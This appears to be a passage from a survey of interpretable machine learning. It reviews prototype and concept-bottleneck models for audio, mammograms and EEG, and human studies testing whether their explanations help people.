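Loiseau, Bouvier and colleagues (2022), in *A Model You Can Hear*, store one playable spectrum for each class, such as a cello or a particular speaker. To compare a recording with the cello's spectrum, the model reshapes the spectrum at every moment. It can change the volume, shift the pitch, and weaken or strengthen the low and high frequencies. The recording belongs to the class whose reshaped spectrum fits best, meaning that it gives the smallest average squared error:

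error(x, k) = (1/T) · Σₜ ‖x[t] − R_k(x)[t]‖²

Here x[t] is the recording's spectrum at moment t, T is the number of moments, and R_k(x)[t] is the reshaped spectrum of class k. The pitch shift multiplies frequencies instead of adding to them, so a note's harmonics remain harmonics.

The model correctly identified the instrument in 99.3% of single notes, out of 33 instruments, and the speaker in 99.9% of speech clips, out of 128 speakers. An ordinary network reached 97.8% and 99.4%. When the model had to group the recordings without labels, its accuracy fell to 34.5% for instruments and 48.6% for speakers, so good reconstruction alone isn't enough for it to group recordings by instrument or speaker.

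The way the model reaches 99% accuracy deserves some suspicion. When Loiseau and colleagues used labels but trained each spectrum only to reproduce its own class, accuracy on the validation clips was 55.1% for instruments and 88.8% for speakers. Adding a penalty for wrong answers raised these figures to 98.9% and 99.9%, while the reconstructions got slightly worse. That penalty also rewards the model for reproducing a recording badly with the wrong spectra. Neural networks choose the volume and pitch after processing the recording, so they could detect a cello and then mistune the flute to make it fit worse. A listener would hear that the flute fits badly but wouldn't know that a better fit was possible.

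Another approach makes only the first step readable. SincNet, which Mirco Ravanelli and Yoshua Bengio introduced in 2018, takes the raw waveform as input. The first layer of an ordinary network for waveforms learns every number in each of its filters, which may be hundreds. SincNet learns just two per filter, the lowest frequency f₁ and the highest frequency f₂ that it lets through, and a formula supplies the rest:

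g[n] = 2f₂ · sinc(2πf₂n) − 2f₁ · sinc(2πf₁n), where sinc(x) = sin(x)/x

A reader can list the bands and see, for example, that one filter covers 300 to 500 Hz. But the filters' outputs then enter an ordinary deep network, and the list doesn't explain what happens there. *Spectrogram features for audio and speech analysis* includes SincNet among the methods for identifying birds. On one bird task the paper cites, a network other than SincNet that used raw waveforms was right 71% of the time, and one that used spectrograms was right 77% of the time.

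### Speech and music concepts with names

Someone has to listen to a component to identify it as a bark, but concept bottlenecks for audio start with named concepts. *From Speech to Editable Concepts* (Zhang and Hain, 2026) uses this approach to predict emotions from speech. It describes each utterance by its words, the speaker's estimated age and sex, and five acoustic concepts: the level and variation of pitch, the level and variation of volume, and the speed of speech. Each acoustic concept takes one of five levels, such as "very low". A language model predicts the emotion from this description alone. The table compares it with a version of the same model that takes the recording as input, using F1 scores in per cent averaged over the emotions.

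| Recordings | From concepts | From audio |
|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D, actors speaking twelve fixed sentences | 45.6 | 78.7 |
| IEMOCAP, acted dialogues | 75.0 | 82.7 |
| MELD, television dialogue | 38.5 | 41.1 |

The acoustic concepts resemble the columns of a table. Standard software measures pitch and volume, and speed is the number of words divided by the duration. These direct measurements solve most of the grounding problem, and using only five coarse steps limits leakage. Age is less reliable, with the right ten-year band for only 36% of CREMA-D utterances. But the concepts are incomplete. They miss so much of what a voice expresses that the score drops by 33 points on CREMA-D, where the words carry no emotion. Bird bottlenecks lose far less accuracy, partly because their scores can contain more information than their names suggest.

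The second half of this model is a language model, which is opaque, so Zhang and Hain deleted one concept at a time to see how it used each one. When they deleted the speed of speech, 48% of its "neutral" answers on CREMA-D changed to "disgust". Neutral sentences in that dataset tend to be spoken faster than disgusted ones, which might not be true in other datasets.

Voice-health researchers need subtler concepts, such as breathiness, which are harder to compute with a formula. In *An Audio Language Model-Based Voice Concept Bottleneck Framework for Interpretable Health Assessment*, Chen and Hirschberg (2026) use an audio language model, which answers questions about recordings, to rate each voice on these concepts from 1 to 5. The average correlation between its ratings and those of experienced clinicians was 0.132 before the researchers trained the model on clinicians' ratings and 0.519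 afterwards. Before this training, the model tended to give any high voice a high "abnormal pitch" score, although clinicians also count unusually low voices as abnormal.

The bottleneck detected depression with 86.2% accuracy in 116 speakers, compared with 72.5% for a classifier using standard acoustic measurements. This version used a second list of concepts, about speaking behaviour, which could not be compared with clinicians' ratings because there were none. In the other test, on 15 speakers, the model recognised the speech disorder dysarthria in 80% of cases, no better than a competing system. Its lead in grading severity (75% against 62.5%) is a difference of one patient out of eight.

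In *A Concept-based approach to Voice Disorder Detection*, Ghia et al. (2025) use a language model to extract concepts from patients' written histories and train an audio network to predict them from the voice, so clinicians don't have to provide new labels. But a history may record things that can't be heard in the voice. The network would then have to infer them from something else, just as the bird models inferred the colour of hidden legs.

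In music, *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?* (2025) examines a model that predicts emotion from seven qualities that musicians rated in 5,000 short excerpts. *Semantic-Aware Interpretable Multimodal Music Auto-Tagging* (2025) combines features from signal processing, neural networks and lyrics, so some features have much better established meanings than others.

### Scoring sounds against words

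*CLAP* (2022), an audio counterpart to CLIP, trained two encoders in the same way on 128,000 pairs of recordings and descriptions, so a user can score how well any phrase matches any sound.

Zhang, Thomaz and Lu (2025), in *Transformation of audio embeddings into interpretable, concept-based representations*, used a later, larger CLAP model to rewrite each recording's embedding z as a sum of word embeddings:

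z ≈ Cw, with every entry of w ≥ 0

The columns of C are the embeddings of 2,000 common tags people gave to sounds in a public collection. A penalty keeps most of the weights w at zero. The equation has the same form as NMF, but it adds up directions in a latent space instead of spectra, so a listener can't play the parts. The method is post-hoc because it describes embeddings CLAP has already computed.

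With 90 to 100 active words per recording, the rewritten embeddings were 93.7% accurate on ESC-50, compared with 93.9% for the originals, and 82.8% accurate on city noise, compared with 82.3%. We can learn little about the words from these accuracies, because image bottlenecks with enough random phrases were just as accurate, and Zhang and colleagues compare several vocabularies but no random one. In one example, a person pours something metal into a dish. The three strongest words are "rainstick", "gold" and "rattling", while a second vocabulary gives "coffee", "bongo" and "rattle". These lists make some sense, but only after one reads the caption.

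In *Do Joint Language-Audio Embeddings Encode Perceptual Timbre Semantics?*, Deng, Pardo and Pappas (2025) ran the missing grounding test for words about timbre, the quality that makes a violin and a flute sound different on the same note. In an earlier study, 34 musically trained listeners had rated 61 instruments on 16 words such as "bright" and "raspy". For each word, Deng and colleagues correlated these ratings with the scores of four audio-text models. The best model, LAION's version of CLAP, had an average correlation of 0.117. Microsoft's version, the family that Zhang, Thomaz and Lu had used, averaged 0.027. On these instruments, a bottleneck that relied on such scores for a concept called "bright" would have performed close to chance.

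LAION-CLAP's embedding can contain an acoustic property even when the matching word fails to pick it out. In *Probing Low-Level Acoustic Attribute Encoding in CLAP Audio Embeddings*, Martel, Hennessy-Priest and Cho (2026) found that a weighted sum of the embedding's features recovers loudness and the length of a room's echo well. Recovering a sound's average frequency in hertz mostly requires a small neural network, but a weighted sum usually works when the frequency is measured on a musical scale. Words match sounds most reliably when they describe echo. When Deng and colleagues gradually applied an echo effect that people had associated with a word, LAION-CLAP's score for the word tended to rise in 83% of cases, compared with 62% for changes in the balance of frequencies.

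People don't share a fixed vocabulary for these qualities either. One project that Deng and colleagues describe reduced 329 words for timbre to 16, and another grouped 784 expressions from French listeners into eight dimensions. A collection of words for audio effects has 4,297 entries. Listeners also can't point to the part of a recording that is "warm", the way two birdwatchers can point at a beak to agree on what "curved" means.

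Software can assign the wrong name even to a sound's source. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) reports that audio language models mistook applause for an "explosion" and a small dog's high-pitched voice for "sneezing".

### Too few labels and too much listening

Labels for what made a sound are fairly common, and the collection behind the 2,000 tags has more than 50,000 recordings. There are far fewer labels for what a sound is like, the equivalent of beak shape and wing colour in birds. The musicians' ratings cover 5,000 excerpts but only seven qualities, which gives about 35,000 averages, whereas CUB has 3.7 million attribute entries.

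Sienkiewicz, Neumann and Modrzejewski (2026), in *ConceptCaps*, tried to fill the gap for music. They kept 1,890 of 5,521 human descriptions of music clips and dropped the rest because their tags were too sparse or unclear. One model learned which attributes go together, a language model turned new combinations into descriptions, and a music generator produced a 30-second clip from each. The dataset has 21,000 clips and 200 attributes, or 4.2 million yes-or-no entries, slightly more than CUB has. But the labels describe what the generator was meant to produce, so a clip may not match its labels. Sienkiewicz and colleagues used CLAP to check the match, although one use of such labels should be to test how well CLAP itself captures musical qualities.

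More labels wouldn't make explanations quicker to check. AudioProtoPNet has five prototypes per species and illustrates each with five clips of five seconds, so hearing all the clips for one species takes more than two minutes. A birdwatcher could look over 25 photographs in far less time. Spectrograms are faster to scan, but as Zhang and colleagues note, they mean little to most people. A listener can't save time by playing several clips at once either, because the sounds would mix.

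## Tests with people: bird photographs, mammograms and EEG recordings

People can draw the wrong conclusion from an explanation even when they have plenty of time to study it. In *HIVE* (Human Interpretability of Visual Explanations), Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) measured how often this happens with images. They ran 19 studies with 50 people each, recruited through the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk.

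The study tested four kinds of explanation. Three come from models that are interpretable by design: BagNet's heat maps, ProtoPNet's matches between a photograph and its prototypes, and the path through a ProtoTree, a decision tree that checks at each branch whether a prototype appears in the photograph. The fourth, GradCAM, is a post hoc method that draws a heat map for an ordinary network.

Kim and colleagues first simplified the explanations from the two prototype models. A ProtoPNet explanation for one bird has ten prototypes, each with a source photograph, a heat map, a score and a weight, so they showed participants little more than the matching regions. The ProtoTree for birds has 511 questions and uses up to ten of them to classify each photograph. This overwhelmed people in pilot studies, so participants answered only the last two.

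### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible answers and tried to pick the correct one, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Kim and colleagues hid the species names in both tasks, so people had to rely on the explanations. The table shows the results on CUB. Its last column covers only photographs the model classified correctly.

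| Explanation | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Correct answer picked out of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

With every method, people accepted more than half of the wrong predictions. ProtoPNet's explanations produced the largest gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong predictions, about 20 points, but even that may be too small to be useful. Suppose a model is right about 80% of photographs, roughly what a good ProtoPNet achieves. Someone who accepts every prediction without looking at the explanation is right 80% of the time. At the acceptance rates in the table, people who see the explanations would be right only 0.8 × 73.2% + 0.2 × 46.4% = 68% of the time.

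GradCAM's 71.2% in the last column is weak evidence for post hoc explanations, because it covers only photographs that the model classified correctly. When the model was wrong, people using GradCAM picked the correct species only 26.4% of the time, about as often as by guessing. Kim and colleagues also asked which of the four answers the model had chosen. With GradCAM, people got this right for 69.2% of the photographs that the model classified correctly and 53.6% of those it got wrong. The heat maps therefore point people to the model's answer, which helps them identify the species only if that answer is right.

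When people were asked the same question about BagNet, they found the model's answer only 50.4% of the time when the model was right. That answer is always the class whose heat map has the highest total, but the maps for the leading candidates look so alike that people can't compare the totals by eye.

Participants also rated how similar each prototype looked to the matching part of the photograph. For ProtoTree, their ratings had almost no correlation (0.06) with the model's similarity scores. Kim and colleagues found no significant agreement for ProtoPNet either.

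People still liked having explanations. On average, they said they would switch to a model without explanations only if it were 6.2 points more accurate for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones such as driving.

### Which prototypes people accept

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, object to several features of HIVE. HIVE covers only two prototype networks, on one dataset, and asks for ratings on fine scales, which different people may use differently. It also hides the similarity scores that the model uses and marks prototypes with rectangles, which can include a bird even when the heat map highlights only the background. The objection to rating scales applies to the similarity ratings but hardly to the distinction task, in which people chose one of four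 answers.

Their own study, also on Mechanical Turk, compared six prototype networks and one method that extracts concepts without classifying anything. They used images of birds, cars and seven groups of cats, dogs and their relatives. They outlined the area where the heat map was strongest instead of using rectangles. Only people who passed a qualification test could take part.

In the first experiment, people saw two prototypes from different methods and chose the one that better showed an identifying part of the animal or car. They chose prototypes from TesNet, which keeps the prototypes of each class at right angles to each other, in 73.26% of its comparisons. In later versions of the task, people could accept both prototypes or neither. In a second experiment, people judged whether a prototype looked like the region it had matched. The table gives percentages for four of the networks.

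| Network | Preferred over other methods' prototypes | Prototype acceptable | Match looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 73.3 | 95.2 | 43.0 |
| ProtoTree | 63.6 | 89.6 | 35.0 |
| ProtoPNet | 51.7 | 65.5 | 40.4 |
| ProtoPool | 47.4 | 61.1 | 31.7 |

The last column is the most worrying. TesNet almost always shows a sensible part of a bird or car, but people thought that the part resembled its match less than half the time. The criticism of HIVE's questions therefore doesn't explain the prototypes' poor results on similarity, because better questions led to much the same finding.

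The reason, according to Davoodi and colleagues, is that a classifier only needs a photograph to be closer to the right prototype than to the wrong ones, even if it is far from all of them. They trained a TesNet with one prototype for each of the seven animal groups. It was about 88% accurate, although the prototypes looked very little like the regions they matched.

In a third experiment, people saw a photograph's ten strongest prototypes, each with a class number and a relative score, and guessed the model's answer. They were right 96.0% of the time with ProtoPNet but only 48.8% with ProtoPool, whose prototypes can each belong to several classes. The high figure shows that people understand the voting. It is little evidence about the pictures, since people could often answer by adding up the scores for each class number without looking at the pictures. *ProtoSSL* (2026) adapts Davoodi and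 colleagues' questions to heart recordings, asking whether a prototype is a good example of the diagnosis and whether its match is convincing.

### Letting users split a prototype

A user could split a prototype that mixes a head with a wing. *Personalized Interpretability* tests a way to do this with PIP-Net. The user sorts the prototype's patches into two groups, the software duplicates the prototype, and a short round of training ties each version to one group while the rest of the network stays fixed.

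For each of three datasets, the researchers selected the ten most mixed-looking prototypes and recruited 18 people. On birds, participants judged 91.7% of these prototypes to be inconsistent. Of the prototypes they split, they rated 88.3% as more consistent after the split. The task took about six minutes. When software split the same kind of prototypes automatically, accuracy on CUB stayed at 84.3%.

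People agreed with one another on 89% of the labels for bird patches but only 50% for pets, perhaps because some pet prototypes mixed more than two things. Participants rated the results of their own edits, which probably made their ratings more generous. Nobody tested whether the new prototypes helped them identify birds or catch the model's mistakes.

### Teaching a model where a radiologist looks

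In medicine, experts can say in advance what a model should look at. *IAIA-BL* (Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues, 2021) describes a prototype network for breast masses in mammograms. Its concepts are three types of margin, or edge of the mass: circumscribed (sharply defined), indistinct (blurred) and spiculated (with spikes, a warning sign of cancer).

An ordinary ProtoPNet reached high accuracy on validation images, but it was using parts of the mammogram that had nothing to do with the mass. The researchers therefore had a radiologist mark the telling parts of the margin on 30 images, and they added a penalty to the training:

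penalty = Σᵢ ( Σ ‖mᵢ ⊙ Aᵢⱼ‖ for prototypes j of the correct margin type + Σ ‖Aᵢⱼ‖ for all other prototypes )

Aᵢⱼ is the map of similarities between image i and prototype j. The mask mᵢ is 0 at the pixels the radiologist marked and 1 everywhere else, and ⊙ multiplies the two pixel by pixel. The bars mean the square root of the sum of squares. Suppose an image has four pixels, the radiologist marked only the first, and a prototype's similarities are (3, 0, 4, 0). If the prototype has the correct margin type, the mask removes the 3 and the penalty is 4. If it has the wrong type, it shouldn't respond anywhere, so the penalty is √(9 + 16) = 5. For images without detailed markings, the mask is 1 only outside the mass.

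IAIA-BL makes its prediction in two steps. It first computes a score for each margin type from the similarities to 11 prototypes, averaging the best nine of 196 positions where ProtoPNet would use only the best one. A formula with three weights then turns the margin scores into a probability of cancer:

malignancy score = −16 · circumscribed − 10 · indistinct + 6 · spiculated

probability = 1/(1 + e^(−(malignancy score − 155)/100))

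With invented margin scores of −10, −5 and 10, the malignancy score is 160 + 50 + 60 = 270 and the probability is 76%. With scores of 5, −5 and −10, the probability is 8%. A doctor can read this part as easily as the disease-risk table. Joint training might have let the cancer labels distort the margin scores, so the researchers trained this part separately, after the rest of the model.

The dataset has 1,136 images from 484 patients. The researchers excluded margins that were obscured or too rare, leaving 516 images, 78 of them for testing. IAIA-BL named the right margin type for 83% of the test images. The table compares it with a plain ProtoPNet and with an ordinary network explained by GradCAM. AUROC again measures ranking, and the last two rows show the share of the most highlighted pixels that fell in the right place.

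| Measure | IAIA-BL | ProtoPNet | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC for margin type | 0.951 | 0.911 | 0.947 |
| Highlights inside the mass | 94% | 51% | 45% |
| Highlights on the marked margin | 41% | 24% | 21% |

The markings greatly changed which parts of the image the model uses as evidence, without visibly reducing its accuracy. But most of the highlighted pixels still fall outside the marked margin, and highlights can fail to show the influence of the surroundings, as they did with the bird photographs. One radiologist labelled all the margins, so the model may have learned some of that person's habits.

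IAIA-BL predicted cancer with an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.87 for an ordinary network that could use the whole image and 0.91 for radiologists' estimates. With so few test images, the difference between the two models could easily be due to chance. The three margin types are incomplete, since density, the patient's age and other signs also matter. A later model from this line of work, *FPN-IAIA-BL* (2024), uses prototypes at several scales to show finer details of the margin.

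Barnett and colleagues left tests with doctors to future work. In *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), a radiologist rated explanations from another ProtoPNet for breast masses. She was satisfied with 89% of the explanations for cancer predictions but only 50% of those for benign ones. Her ratings are one person's opinion, and HIVE's participants were often convinced by explanations for wrong answers.

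### Reading EEG recordings with a model's help

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Hospitals use it to watch for seizures in critically ill patients, but few staff can read it well. In *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (2022; published in *NEJM AI* in 2024), Barnett, Guo and colleagues built a prototype model for this task and tested it with people.

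The model sorts 50-second recordings into seizures, four other potentially harmful patterns, and everything else. Its training and test data contain 50,697 recordings from 2,711 patients, labelled by 124 raters. Each of its 45 prototypes is a real recording that at least 20 raters had labelled. Thirty prototypes each represent one class, and the other 15 represent cases between two classes, which are common.

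The model's average AUROC was 0.91, compared with 0.89 for the opaque network that supplied its backbone. The opaque network was designed for ten-second recordings, so the longer ones may explain some of the gain. The researchers acknowledge that a clinician comparing a recording with a prototype must still guess whether the two count as similar because of their amplitude, the spacing of their peaks or something else.

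Eight people completed the user study, including a nurse, an EEG technician and several doctors, none of them EEG experts. Each classified the same 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart, once with the model's help and once without. Whether they had help first was random. Average accuracy was 47% without the model and 71% with it. Everyone was more accurate with help, by 11 to 39 percentage points, and people took about seven seconds longer per recording.

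This design can separate the effect of the model's help from differences between people, since each person serves as their own comparison. The random order and the two-week gap also limit the effects of practice and memory. But the screen showed a similar prototype together with a bar chart of the model's probability for each class. No group saw only the bar chart, so the study can't separate the benefit of the explanation from the benefit of the prediction.

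The model's prediction could explain the whole gain. If the model was right on 80 of the 100 recordings, participants who always copied its top answer would have gained 33 points on average, more than the 24 they actually gained. The participants' comments are inconclusive. One found the probabilities useful, and another thought the model struggled most with finding comparable recordings.

### Studies that separate the explanation from the answer

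*Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of prototype networks in medical imaging, found only two studies that tested the explanations with people, and only one of those involved practising clinicians. In that study, by Nicolson and colleagues, ten clinicians estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images, first alone, then with the model's predictions, and finally with both its predictions and explanations. The explanations made them more confident but did not significantly change how much they trusted or relied on the model, and some clinicians did worse with the explanations than without. Since the explanations always came last, practice may also have affected the results.

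Concept bottlenecks help differently, by letting users correct the concepts. Simulated corrections often improve the model's answers, but real users may correct different concepts, or correct them wrongly. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) gave 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology a bottleneck with 22 skin concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale". Each participant diagnosed ten photographs as melanoma or a harmless growth.

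Seven of the 12 used the sliders. They made 93 changes, only 14 of which changed the model's diagnosis. The changes generally maintained or improved the accuracy of the concepts, but mostly didn't improve the diagnosis. Furby and colleagues conclude that the model and the doctors give the concepts different weights. But almost half of the changes were probably attempts to explore the model, so the results are a poor test of what careful corrections would achieve.

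Participants were right 78.6% of the time with the sliders and 78.0% without them. The model alone was right on 70% of these photographs, but nobody made diagnoses without the model, so the study doesn't show whether it helped.

Furby and colleagues also had 104 people play blackjack with a model's advice. The concepts were card values, which a player can check at a glance. Seeing them raised the share of correct moves from 84.6% to 91.0% with an accurate model and from 78.1% to 81.4% with a less accurate one. Letting players change the concepts did not improve their play significantly further, but each group had only 13 people.

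The study of emails and sparrows by Bogani and colleagues is much larger than the EEG study and, unlike it, includes a group of people who saw only the model's answer. In both tasks, roughly two thirds of the gain over working alone came from the answer, and the extra gain from the concepts could be due to chance.

Corrections seemed to help only when the concepts were easy to see. People correctly classified 88% of the sparrows for which they changed a concept and 79% of the others. For emails, whose concepts are more subjective, the figures were 82% and 83%. In both tasks, people who had changed concepts were less inclined to think the model could beat a novice than people who had seen only its answer. They may have been reacting reasonably to the mistakes they found.

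### Why the clinical results look better

HIVE and the EEG study seem to contradict each other mainly because they reward different behaviour. HIVE's distinction task hid the model's choice, so participants had to use the explanations to find the right answer. In the EEG study, participants could do well by trusting the model, which was better at the task than they were. They also had far more room to improve, since they started from 47% with six classes, whereas Bogani and colleagues' participants started from 73% or more with two.

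The EEG recordings were also unusually clear cases, since the researchers chose ones on which the experts largely agreed. The ultrasound and skin studies were also done with clinicians but found no clear benefit from explanations or corrections, so working with clinicians doesn't by itself produce better results.

The medical explanations may still be better than those for birds. IAIA-BL learned from a radiologist's markings, and the EEG model has 45 prototypes from carefully labelled recordings, while ProtoPNet has 2,000 bird prototypes learned from species names alone. To test whether the markings help doctors, researchers could show them explanations from IAIA-BL and a plain ProtoPNet for the same mammograms, with the same predictions.

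The EEG study lacks a third round in which people see only the bar chart. That round would need more than eight people to detect the prototypes' effect, unless they help a great deal. The study collected 800 answers with the model's help, about as many as each group gave in Bogani and colleagues' study, where a difference of two to four points could still be due to chance.
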